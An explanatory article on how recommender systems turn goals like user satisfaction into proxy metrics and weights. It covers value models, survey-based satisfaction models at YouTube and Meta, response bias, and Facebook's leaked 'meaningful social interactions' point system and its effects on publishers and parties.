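# Transparency of recommender system objectives and the effects of undisclosed proxy metrics

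## What does a recommender system optimise, and where do proxy metrics come in?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items (posts, videos, products) shown to each user. Unlike a search engine, it works without a typed query. When someone opens an app, the system picks a few dozen items from a stock that can run into the billions. Recommender systems grew out of the collaborative filtering programs of the 1990s, which predicted a person's tastes from the choices of similar people. Social networks, video and music services, news sites and online shops now depend on them, and one app usually runs many. Instagram has more than 1,000 machine learning models, according to Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025), and they rank comments, notifications and suggestions of whom to tag as well as the main feed.

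A recommender system needs a number to rank items by. Its objective is the quantity that the system, or the team that runs it, is set to increase. Server logs don't directly record much of what a company might want to increase, such as user satisfaction, so engineers use something they can measure instead, called a proxy metric. Since about 2015, several large platforms have said that satisfaction, wellbeing or social responsibility is part of their objective, but they have seldom published which proxies they use for these goals or how much weight the proxies get. How much such a statement commits a company to depends on where in the system the proxy is used.

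### The ranking steps

Companies keep most details of their systems private, but the outline is well known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blog posts, employees' papers, press investigations and leaked documents. Automated moderation first removes items that break the platform's policies. Candidate generation then cuts the remaining items, potentially millions, to about 500 that the user might want. Ranking scores each candidate and sorts the list. Re-ranking adjusts the list as a whole, for instance to keep a single political story from filling the screen, and the user sees the top of the result.

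Meta (2023) has published a fuller account of one such system, Explore, the part of Instagram where people discover new content. Its retrieval step (Meta's name for candidate generation) draws on several sources. One is a pair of neural networks that turn the user and each item into lists of numbers. Engineers train the pair so that the two lists are close together when the user is likely to engage with the item, for example by liking it. A light model then scores thousands of candidates by predicting which ones a heavier model would rank near the top. The heavier model takes the best 100 and predicts how likely the user is to click, like, ask to see less, and so on. A formula combines these predictions into one score. Final rules can remove or demote potentially harmful items and separate posts by the same author.

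The order of the steps matters for any claim about satisfaction, because a satisfaction term in the final formula can only reorder the candidates that reach it. On Explore, at least one of the routes by which candidates reach that formula selects for likely engagement.

### The value model

Engagement means recorded user actions on items, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. The formula that combines the predictions is the value model, and its usual form is a weighted sum:

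score = weight₁ × P(reaction₁) + weight₂ × P(reaction₂) + …

Here P(reaction) is the predicted probability that this user will react to this item in this way, and the value model multiplies it by the weight. Reactions that show displeasure get a negative weight. Meta's formula for Explore, for example, adds terms for a click and a like and subtracts one for "see less". Engineers train the prediction models only for accuracy, while the company sets the weights to reflect which reactions it considers worth having.

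Critics often describe recommender systems as optimising for engagement. Thorburn and colleagues accept this description for the core of the formula but add that no real platform ranks on engagement alone, since value models also contain terms for such things as low-quality news. Practitioners writing in Lawfare, several of whom work on Instagram's policies, likewise point to signals such as a post's freshness and users' survey answers. This is a fair list of what goes into the formula, but it omits the weight given to each term. A small invented example shows how much the weights matter.

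Suppose a platform predicts three things about each item: that the user will like it, that the user will reply to it, and that the user would say "satisfied" if a survey asked. Its value model is

score = 1 × P(like) + 10 × P(reply) + w × P(satisfied)

The ratio of one to ten between likes and replies is realistic. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's reading of the ranking code that the social network X published in August 2026, gives a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply. Two items compete for the top position:

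| Item | P(like) | P(reply) | P(satisfied) | Score with w = 0.5 | Score with w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Users are twice as likely to be satisfied with B, but A scores higher on likes and replies alone, 0.60 to 0.40, because replies are weighted so heavily. Adding satisfaction with weight w ranks B first only if w is above ⅔. At a lower weight, such as 0.5, a company could still truthfully say "we include satisfaction", even though the satisfaction term would not change the order of these two items.

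The definition of "satisfied" can matter as much as the weight. If the company keeps w = 1 but counts only the most enthusiastic survey answer as "satisfied", the predictions fall to 0.10 for A and 0.20 for B. The scores are then 0.70 and 0.60, so A ranks first again.

A term's weight alone doesn't show how important it is, because the weight multiplies a probability and some reactions are much rarer than others. X's code gives a report (a complaint about a post) a weight of −234 and a like a weight of 0.5, which led to a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is a mistake because the formula uses the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, which is usually so small that it needs a large weight to affect the score noticeably.

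### How a goal gets into the system

Designers have to turn satisfaction into a number before they can give it a weight. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) compared cases in which large companies modified their recommenders to serve some value, and found the same three steps in each. In the first, identification, designers notice a bad outcome and name a concept for it. In the second, operationalisation, they choose a concrete procedure for detecting the concept, usually a model that learns from examples labelled by paid workers or by users' own behaviour. In the third, adjustment, they change the system to make the concept more or less common, as measured by that procedure.

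Clickbait went through all three steps. Early systems often ranked items by the chance of a click, which rewarded attention-grabbing titles over quality, and designers gave the problem a name. They first tried to detect it with simple behavioural measures, such as dwell time (the time a reader spends on a page before returning to the recommendations) and the ratio of clicks to shares. Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on headlines that people had marked as clickbait, and Stray and colleagues judge that such classifiers work better than hand-made measures. A company can announce the first step ("we are reducing clickbait") without disclosing the second, which defines clickbait, or the third, which determines how strongly the system acts on that definition.

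In their account, adjustment most commonly happens at training, at launch or at serving, when the system assembles a feed. A goal can therefore sit in four places: the targets that models learn to predict, the weights, the demotion rules that apply after scoring, and the metrics that teams use to decide which changes go live. The weights are listed separately because an engineer can change them without retraining any model.

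Training targets come first because a weight can only multiply a prediction that some model makes; if no model predicts satisfaction, no weight can be applied to it. In some systems the weights are built into the training targets. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the platform assigns a value to each kind of past behaviour and trains a neural network on those values to produce the ranking score directly. Several companies have recently gone further. At Yandex Music, a single model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages, and learned its finer preferences from a larger "teacher" model (Lipkina, 2026, *Gryphon-v2*). *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes an online shopping system in which a reward model, trained on logged user feedback, evaluates whole screens of items in place of hand-set rules. These designs are still less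 common. Most recommenders that generate their suggestions directly serve only as the first stage of an ordinary pipeline, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). Where they do take over the final ranking, a list of weights may no longer describe the objective, so an outsider would have to ask about training labels and rewards.

The weights often change. Companies may set them by hand, vary them from user to user or let an algorithm choose them. A change in the interface can also force a revision. For example, a bigger "like" button attracts more likes, so each like means less. According to Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which follows X's code releases, the company changed its weight on "not interested" four times between August and early December 2026.

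Demotion rules can change the ranking that the formula produces. X multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. If this rule were applied to the worked example with w = 1, and the user followed the author of A but not the author of B, B's score would drop from 1.00 to 0.75 and A's would stay at 0.90. The less satisfying item, A, would again rank first, although the satisfaction weight had not changed.

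Team metrics, the figures a company uses to judge a product team or decide whether to launch a change, affect the feed indirectly. Teams usually try a change on a small group of users first and compare them with the rest, in what is called an A/B test. People then negotiate over the results. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a synthesis whose contributors include staff of Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a hypothetical change that makes recommended news more politically diverse but lowers engagement. Managers have to agree that the gain in diversity is worth the loss in engagement. If they do, the team may set a "guardrail", a limit on how much of the gain later changes may undo.

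Outsiders have a harder time establishing what companies count as a gain in practice. Moehring and colleagues state that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Meta's engineers, explaining how Instagram weighs a new model's benefit against its computing cost, write that a 1% increase in time spent on the app might justify doubling the cost, while 0.05% probably would not. This example from a blog post about infrastructure doesn't prove a launch policy, but it suggests that time spent matters in these decisions. Instagram launches more than ten such model changes a week, so even a slight bias in the launch criterion could add up.

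The team metric can also set the weights. Meta describes using Bayesian optimisation for Explore. Engineers choose a "goal metric" and the largest acceptable drop in certain other metrics, and software searches for the weights that most improve the goal metric within those limits, sometimes for more than a month. If the goal metric were time spent, the search would raise the weight on satisfaction only as far as satisfied users stay longer. The objective would still be time spent, even though the value model included a satisfaction term. Conversely, a company that launches only changes that improve survey answers is pursuing a kind of satisfaction, even if its formula has no satisfaction term.

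### Proxy metrics, construct validity and Goodhart's law

All four places need numbers, and these are nearly always proxies. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues sorts them by source into user behaviour, surveys, and labels from human raters. Behavioural data is cheap to collect and many orders of magnitude more plentiful than the other two, which largely explains why engagement remains central to ranking even in companies that would like to measure something better.

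A proxy's quality depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is named after. Computer scientists took the idea from the social sciences, where researchers often study "constructs", such as socioeconomic status, that they can't observe directly and must infer from data. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) adapted the idea to computational systems and broke it into several tests, which apply readily to recommenders. Clicks are a plausible measure of interest, since people do click on what interests them, but they don't reliably separate interest from other reasons for clicking, because a misleading headline also collects clicks from readers who leave at once. Watch time is incomplete because it records that someone stayed for two hours but not whether they were glad of it afterwards, and many people say they watch more television than they endorse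 in retrospect. A metric can also be valid for some users and not others. If dwell time stands for satisfaction, older people who read slowly will look more satisfied than they are.

A proxy that passes these tests can still fail later. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its meaning once people or machines are set to increase it. The standard example is the school test, which tells less about what pupils know once their progression depends on the score and teachers start teaching to the test. In a recommender, the ranking picks the items that score highest on the metric from an enormous stock, including those that score highly for the wrong reason. Publishers and creators also learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it. Clicks, for example, were a passable sign of interest until systems ranked by them and publishers changed their headlines to attract more.

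Replacing the proxy does not end the problem. Stray and colleagues warn that a move from clicks to time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but could increase addiction, which is harder to quantify. X's formula, for example, rewards posts that are likely to draw replies, which gives authors a reason to fish for them. In November 2026 the company added labels for posts that appear to do so. According to Mick, a labelled post's predicted replies are removed from its score, as described in X's code, though one switch is missing from the public code and the rule may not yet be live. If it is, replies now count in a post's favour only when a second model classifies the post as not fishing for them.

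## How does a satisfaction survey become part of the ranking?

A company that doubts whether clicks and replies reveal satisfaction can ask its users directly. A satisfaction survey puts a question about an item or a session to a sample of them. The answers can't rank anything on their own, because almost no pairing of a user with an item has one. On a large platform that Google researchers studied, users answered about 2% of the surveys they saw, and only about one in thousands of recorded engagements came with an answer, as Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) report in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*. Engineers therefore use the few answers they have to predict the rest:

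1. The company picks users or sessions at random and asks about an item the person saw recently.
2. Engineers turn each answer into a label, for instance "satisfied" for four or five stars out of five.
3. They train a model to predict the label from data about the user, the item and the context, such as the device and the time of day.
4. The system runs this model for people who never answered and feeds the prediction into the value model, or into the reward that trains another part of the system.

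The P(satisfied) term in the earlier worked example would be a prediction of this kind.

### YouTube's first satisfaction models

*YouTube sharpens how it recommends videos despite fears of isolating users* (Arab News, 2017) reports that YouTube began using survey answers in its recommendations in January 2017. Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, had watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realised that nothing in the company's data recorded how much he liked it. YouTube surveyed nearly 10% of its users. One version asked people to rate a video from the past week on a five-step scale from "one of the best" to "one of the worst". The company put less emphasis on thumbs up and thumbs down, which people use with varying intent.

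The same report still described viewing time as YouTube's main goal. Executives also admitted that satisfaction has nothing to do with accuracy, and that if a viewer rated a video as one of the best of the week, the system would recommend it more widely even if it called the moon landing a hoax.

Two years later Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, described how YouTube ranked the few hundred candidates for the next video. A single neural network predicted several reactions at once. The authors sorted these into engagement (clicks and time spent) and satisfaction (likes, dismissals and ratings), and combined the predictions by what they call "weighted multiplication". They don't print the formula, but the usual form is

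score = P₁^w₁ × P₂^w₂ × …

with each prediction raised to the power of its weight. Multiplying has a different effect from adding. A prediction close to zero can sink an item however well it does on the others. The weight still decides how much satisfaction matters, though. If the exponent on satisfaction is 1, doubling the prediction doubles the score, but if it is 0.1, doubling the prediction raises the score by only 7%. YouTube's engineers tuned the weights by hand to get the best results on both engagement and satisfaction.

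The main technical problem was that the predictions interfere with one another. A network that shares all its inner layers between tasks can improve at predicting clicks and get worse at predicting ratings. Zhao and colleagues split part of the network into small sub-networks called experts, and gave each task a "gate" that decides how much to draw on each expert. For task k, the mixture is

fᵏ(x) = g₁ᵏ(x) f₁(x) + … + gₙᵏ(x) fₙ(x)

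where x is the network's internal description of the viewer, video and context, fᵢ is the output of expert i, and the gate's values gᵢᵏ add up to one.

In a live test on YouTube, a network with eight experts raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and the survey-based satisfaction metric by 3.07%, compared with a smaller network without experts. A larger network without experts, using as much computation as the eight-expert network, raised the satisfaction metric by 1.89%, so much of the gain came from size and about 1.2 percentage points came from the experts themselves. The paper uses "satisfaction" both for the signals the network learned from, which were mostly behaviour such as likes and dismissals, and for the survey ratings measured in the test. Someone told in 2019 only that YouTube "optimises for satisfaction" could not have known which the company meant.

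### Response bias

People who answer surveys aren't a fair sample of those who see them. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020), in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, found that response rates rose with the rating, which can distort the result.

Suppose 1,000 viewers see a survey, and 600 of them are satisfied. If 5% of the satisfied viewers and 2% of the other 400 answer, the survey collects 30 satisfied answers and 8 dissatisfied ones. The raw score is 30 out of 38, or 79%, although only 60% of the viewers are satisfied. Dividing each group's answers by its response rate gives 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600 satisfied viewers and 8 ÷ 0.02 = 400 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true 60%. Each satisfied answer then counts as 20 viewers and each dissatisfied answer as 50.

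Statisticians call this inverse propensity weighting. In the 2020 paper the researchers applied it to the training of the satisfaction model, which adjusts itself to make the following sum as small as possible:

L = Σ [1 ÷ P(answer | user, item, context)] × error(actual rating, predicted rating)

The sum runs over all the surveys that people answered. A second part of the same network estimates P(answer), the probability that this person would answer a survey about this item. Since people ignored about 98% of surveys, the researchers trained this part on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then scaled its predictions back to the true response rate.

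The invented example starts from the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied viewers. No company knows these rates, because it can't tell how many of the viewers who didn't answer were dissatisfied. The network has to estimate P(answer) from data about the user, item and context, so the method removes only the part of the bias that those data can predict. If the data didn't separate the two groups at all, the network would give everyone the average response rate of 3.8%, and the weighted score would still be 79%.

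The researchers also capped the weights, accepting some remaining bias, because a few answers with enormous weights make training unstable. If the caps in the example limited the response rates used for weighting to between 2.5% and 4%, the 30 satisfied answers would count as 750 viewers and the 8 dissatisfied ones as 320, and the estimate would be 70%.

Even this partial correction helped in a live test. The researchers grouped users by how often they answered surveys and compared rankings that used the corrected model with those that used the uncorrected one. With the corrected model, unsatisfying engagement fell in almost every group, most of all among people who seldom answer, but rose slightly among those who answer most often. The researchers report a significant overall fall but don't give its size.

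Response bias can also mislead a company that has already built its model and uses surveys to judge a change. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment in an A/B test doesn't remove the problem, because answering remains optional. Suppose a new design leaves the same 600 viewers satisfied but raises their response rate from 5% to 6%. Satisfied answers go from 30 out of 38 to 36 out of 44, and the raw score rises from 79% to 82%. The product team would record a gain in satisfaction even though no viewer was more satisfied than before.

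### Satisfaction as a training reward

Predicted satisfaction can also affect which items reach the final ranking formula. In reinforcement learning, a system makes recommendations, receives a number called a reward for each, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. The 2021 paper by Christakopoulou and colleagues describes a candidate generator trained this way. If the reward were based only on engagement, the generator would learn to pick whatever kept people engaged.

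The researchers had evidence that finishing more of an item did not always mean being more satisfied with it. They examined more than two million interactions for which they had a survey answer. People who gave higher ratings had typically finished more of the item, but people who had finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

They therefore multiplied the two:

reward = engagement × g(p)

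p is the predicted probability that the user would rate the item four or five out of five. The simplest version, in which g(p) equals p, reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfied engagement. A version with a threshold, in which g(p) equals p if p is above 0.75 and zero otherwise, worked better.

The threshold makes the satisfaction prediction work mainly as a gate. To see this, let engagement be minutes watched, which simplifies the real signal:

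| Video | Minutes watched | p | Reward without threshold | Reward with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, doubtful | 30 | 0.70 | 21 | 0 |
| Long, fairly satisfying | 30 | 0.80 | 24 | 24 |
| Short, very satisfying | 10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The threshold removes the video whose predicted probability of satisfaction, p, is below 0.75. Among the videos that pass, the longer one still scores far higher than the one people like best, because p can vary only between 0.75 and 1 while minutes can vary many times over. Such a system optimizes for engagement among videos that people will probably be satisfied with.

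Most survey answers were favourable, so the satisfaction model could do well by predicting that everyone was satisfied with everything. The researchers therefore counted each dissatisfied answer several times in training, and found that a factor of three or five worked best. They also trained the recommender on engagement alone until the satisfaction model was reliable enough to use.

The live experiment lasted over a month. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because survey answers are scarce, the researchers relied mainly on another model's predictions of the survey answer for every item a user engaged with. By this measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%.

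The researchers call these predicted scores "ground truth", but the scores are estimates from a model, and part of the measured gain may reflect agreement between two models that predict the same survey. Predicting "satisfied or not" gave better results than predicting the number of stars, which the researchers suspected was possibly because the measuring model was trained in a similar way. Likes also rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. These changes in behaviour are better evidence because the satisfaction model used none of these signals.

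Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) published these results again as *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, but the experiments date from 2021 or earlier. The researchers do not name the platform in any of these papers on response bias and reward, calling it only a commercial recommendation platform. YouTube is the most likely candidate, because the five-point scale and the cut-off at four match its description of its own surveys.

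### What YouTube and Meta say they do now

YouTube's company post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* defines "valued watchtime" as time spent on videos that viewers consider valuable, and counts only videos that receive four or five stars in the survey. A model predicts the answers that other viewers would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against real answers kept out of the training data, but the post gives no figure for their accuracy. Valued watchtime still measures time, so an hour-long video that earns four stars adds more to it than a five-minute video that earns five.

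YouTube's current help page for creators states two goals: to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". It lists survey responses among many signals, along with likes, shares, comments and "not interested" feedback. A shorter public page, *Recommendations*, also mentions feedback from satisfaction surveys. Neither page gives the survey question, the accuracy of the predictions or their weight in the ranking. The details in the research papers may be out of date.

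Meta has been more specific about Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), it shows a one-question survey every day in randomly selected viewing sessions. The question is "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from one to five. Engineers reduce the answers to two classes and train a small model to predict them. They describe its output as the probability that a user is "satisfied" with the video, although the survey asked about interests. A video about a football club's worst defeat could match a fan's interests without satisfying them, so the survey may lack construct validity as a measure of satisfaction.

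Meta compared the model with the hand-made rule it had previously used to infer people's interests:

| Measure | Meaning | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | Share of predicted matches that viewers rated as matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | Share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

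The model's precision rose from 48.3% to 63.2%, so more than a third of the videos it marks as matches are not matches in the viewer's opinion. The trade site Social Media Today reported that alignment with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%, but this compares the old precision with the new accuracy.

The three measures together also imply that viewers rated about 39% of the surveyed videos as matches. Always guessing "no match" would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the old rule. The survey model is a clear improvement, but its accuracy looks less impressive when compared with that 61%.

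In the final formula, Meta gives videos with a high predicted interest "a modest boost" and lowers the rank of those with a low one. It also uses the predictions to revise its profile of each user's interests and to train the models that retrieve candidates, so the survey influences which candidates reach the final formula.

The survey model still depends partly on engagement. It sits on top of the main ranking model and takes that model's predictions of users' behaviour as inputs, along with some new features. In effect, the system learns from the survey which combinations of behaviour go with a good answer. Other companies face the same shortage of survey answers. According to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), most existing methods still depend on behavioural proxies, strong causal assumptions or training away from the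 live system. *USM* (2024), by TikTok researchers, starts from the related problem that negative feedback is rarer than positive feedback and so counts for less in ranking. It describes using surveys in the feed to predict and limit bad experiences.

In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, Meta's model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and user retention also improved. These results give Meta a good reason to keep the model, but showing how much Meta values the survey for its own sake would require a case in which survey ratings rose and engagement fell.

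### Short-term proxies for long-term satisfaction

A good rating for one video is itself only a proxy if the goal is satisfaction over months or years. Companies can't wait that long for every training label, so they look for an immediate measure that predicts a later outcome. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), all at Meta, tested three survey questions for this purpose. Between about 59,000 and 76,000 people in 18 countries answered each one. The researchers predicted who would return the next day, first from behaviour and other user data alone, and then with one survey answer added.

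| Information added to behaviour and user data | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the viewer's time | 78.0% |
| How far it matched the viewer's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the viewer was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question made a statistically significant difference, which is unsurprising because it comes closest to asking about the outcome itself. Its answers correlated with those to the "worth your time" question at 0.63, so the two share about 40% of their variation. People who watch out of habit and regret it can truthfully answer that they are very likely to return. Choosing survey questions by how well they predict return visits therefore favours the kind of "satisfaction" that brings people back, whether or not they are glad of it.

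The researchers interviewed eight Americans to check that people understood the new question. They reported 87.5% agreement, or seven people out of eight, which is thin support for a survey in 18 countries.

Bakhshi and colleagues published more of their ranking formula than most companies do. They add a bonus or a penalty to the existing score:

final score = base score + α if p > 0.76

final score = base score − β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38

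where p is the predicted probability that the viewer would call a return likely. Between the two thresholds the score doesn't change. In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large (±0.026). Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" feedback by 2.6%. The researchers acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test can't establish any benefit to users in the longer run.

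### The choices inside a survey metric

Companies can follow the same four steps and still build quite different metrics. To interpret one, an outsider would need to know at least the following:

| Choice | YouTube | Meta's interest survey | Meta's return survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Rating of the video in stars | Match with the viewer's interests | Likelihood of returning for similar posts |
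| Timing | In one 2017 version, up to a week later | Just after viewing | Just after the recommendation |
| Scale and cut-off | Four or five stars out of five count | One to five; cut-off not given | Top two answers against bottom two; neutral answers left out |
| Who is sampled | Nearly 10% of users in 2017 | A random share of daily sessions; size not given | Random recommendations, skipped videos included |
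| Prediction accuracy | Not given | 71.5% | At the bonus threshold, 80% of positive predictions correct |
| Weight | Not given | "A modest boost" | Thresholds given; α and β not given |

The survey's timing affects what the answers mean. People asked a week later have had time to regret a video, but also to forget it. Bakhshi and colleagues asked immediately to avoid memory errors, so they recorded viewers' opinions before any second thoughts.

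Survey sampling determines which items the model has direct evidence about. The surveys in the two Google papers asked about items the user had already engaged with, so a model trained on those answers has no direct evidence about items that people scrolled past, though it may have to score similar ones. Meta's return survey also includes skipped videos, so its answers cover a wider range of recommendations.

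A survey can have almost no effect on the ranking if its weight is too small, as in the earlier worked example. In Bakhshi and colleagues' formula, a tiny bonus α would leave the order almost unchanged, however well the company words its question and predicts the answers.

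## What did Facebook's wellbeing metric measure, and what did it change?

In January 2018 Facebook (now Meta) told its product teams to pursue "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) and gave users' wellbeing as the reason. It did not publish the formula it used to measure these interactions. The formula became public in the autumn of 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to US regulators and Congress. Outsiders can therefore compare what Facebook said about this metric with how it worked, which is rarely possible for a ranking objective.

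### What Facebook said in 2017 and 2018

The public argument began with research on two ways of using social media. *Hard Questions* (Ginsberg and Burke, 2017), a post by two Facebook researchers, distinguished passive use, such as scrolling through posts, from active use, such as messaging friends and commenting. It cited an experiment in which students who read Facebook for ten minutes were in a worse mood at the end of the day than students who posted or talked to friends. In a study that Facebook ran with Carnegie Mellon University, people who exchanged more messages, comments and Timeline posts reported improvements in loneliness, depression and social support. The link was stronger when the exchanges were with close friends, and broadcasting status updates alone was not enough.

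Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already feel better may write to their friends more. Even taken at face value, it supports only the narrow claim that one-to-one exchanges with people someone is close to improve wellbeing. In one of the cited studies, people who liked twice as many posts as average reported worse mental health, which is evidence against counting clicks as wellbeing.

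On 11 January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that product teams would change their goal from "relevant content" to meaningful social interactions. Mosseri (2018), who then ran News Feed, explained the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank those posts higher. Publishers and businesses would lose reach, especially those whose posts drew few comments. Mosseri did not disclose the weights used in the ranking.

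Three weeks later, an investor asked how the company would define success. According to the transcript of Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, Zuckerberg answered that it would count interactions "on the platform and off" that people reported as meaningful. He described a survey panel of thousands of people and called it a myth that Facebook designed News Feed to optimise for time, likes or comments.

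On the same call he said that recent changes had cut time spent on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day. Spread over the 1.4 billion people who then used Facebook daily, that is about two minutes each. The figure covers the last quarter of 2017, before the January announcement, so it doesn't measure the effect of MSI ranking. In its results release, Facebook (2018) attributed the drop to changes that included showing fewer viral videos. The lost time also brought in relatively little revenue. The finance chief told investors that passive video earned less per minute than other uses, and the chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, said the effect on revenue was "certainly not clearly negative".

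### The leaked formula

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, first reported the internal point system in the Wall Street Journal. A fuller account by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report on the same leak, gives these values for the first half of 2018:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
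| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz reported that an RSVP counted for 30 points. A comment was significant if it had at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

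An invented example shows what the formula rewards. It assumes that interactions between friends count in full:

| Post | Likes | Angry reactions | Significant comments | Points before closeness | Final points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo, seen by friends | 30 | 0 | 2 | 90 | 90 |
| Political post, strangers arguing | 5 | 10 | 12 | 415 | 124.5 |

Facebook's metric deducted 70% of the points for a long comment from a stranger, but the comment was still worth nine likes from friends. A comment such as "you are a complete idiot" was long enough to qualify, so an argument could still score higher than a post that friends liked.

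Facebook ranked News Feed to encourage as many meaningful social interactions (MSI) as possible, and it used total MSI as a team metric to judge its own success.

Facebook chose the weights in little more than a month. According to an internal note from December 2017, it surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They cared more about who responded than about the type of response, which supports adjusting for closeness. The company also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, and used the results to predict how many more original posts people would then write.

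The weights therefore partly reflect what makes people post, which was a concern for Facebook at the time. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen through 2017, and original posts had been declining for years. Hagey and Horwitz report that people inside Facebook feared users might eventually leave altogether. A company can want its users to be both healthier and more active, as an employee argued in a training video, saying people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But when the two aims conflict, a scale based partly on posting favours activity.

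The scale differs most clearly from the survey results on reshares. Many respondents placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with added text was still worth 30 points on the scale, the same as a significant comment.

MSI therefore had weak construct validity as a measure of meaningful interaction. It measured how much response a post drew and how much effort the response took, and it gave less weight to responses between people who were less close. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society told CNN that Facebook's research looked limited, since the document mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments. The published scale also gave no points for conversations away from Facebook, although Zuckerberg had told investors that they would count.

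A Facebook spokeswoman replied that MSI was not a "sea change", because ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares. She said a significant amount of internal and external research had led to it, and that the company had tested three strengths of the scale on some users before launch.

### Did the feed get better?

Zuckerberg had presented the change as a sacrifice, predicting that time spent and "some measures of engagement" would fall. Hagey and Horwitz report that by August 2018, time on the platform had fallen as expected, but the drop in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Metz cites an internal review from November 2019 that credits MSI with increases in likes and comments between users, daily use, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed. Both findings about time could be right if people spent less time on other parts of Facebook,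 but neither article establishes whether they did.

The evidence on what users thought is mixed. According to one internal memo, they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were more trustworthy. But in repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, Facebook's data scientists found that many users thought the quality of their feeds had declined. Neither article reports any test of whether people became happier or less lonely, the outcome used to justify the change.

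Facebook adjusted MSI when it hurt usage. In April 2018 the company found that the metric was reducing daily Android users in India, and by the end of September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer helped increase sessions (the number of times people open Facebook). If the aim had been wellbeing alone, lower usage would not by itself have been a reason to adjust the metric. More video was also a partial return to the passive viewing that MSI was meant to reduce.

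### Publishers and political parties

Complaints about the content that MSI favoured reached Facebook within the first year. In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say. The list had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while the site's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. His staff felt pressure "to make bad content or underperform".

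BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had an interest in reversing the change, so his email alone is weak evidence. Facebook's own analysis that November gave it some support. An internal researcher found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and saw the same pattern for 13 other popular publishers and web domains. The comments may not have caused the clicks, since a contentious subject could attract both. Either way, a publisher that saw this pattern in its own figures would have had reason to choose contentious subjects.

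Traffic figures are harder to interpret. In the first half of 2018, traffic fell from the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart, a right-wing news site. Facebook had warned that publishers would lose reach. Breitbart's loss suggests that the change didn't help every divisive outlet, though the figures cover all traffic, not just visits from Facebook.

Political parties made a complaint similar to Peretti's. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported what European parties had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on Facebook.

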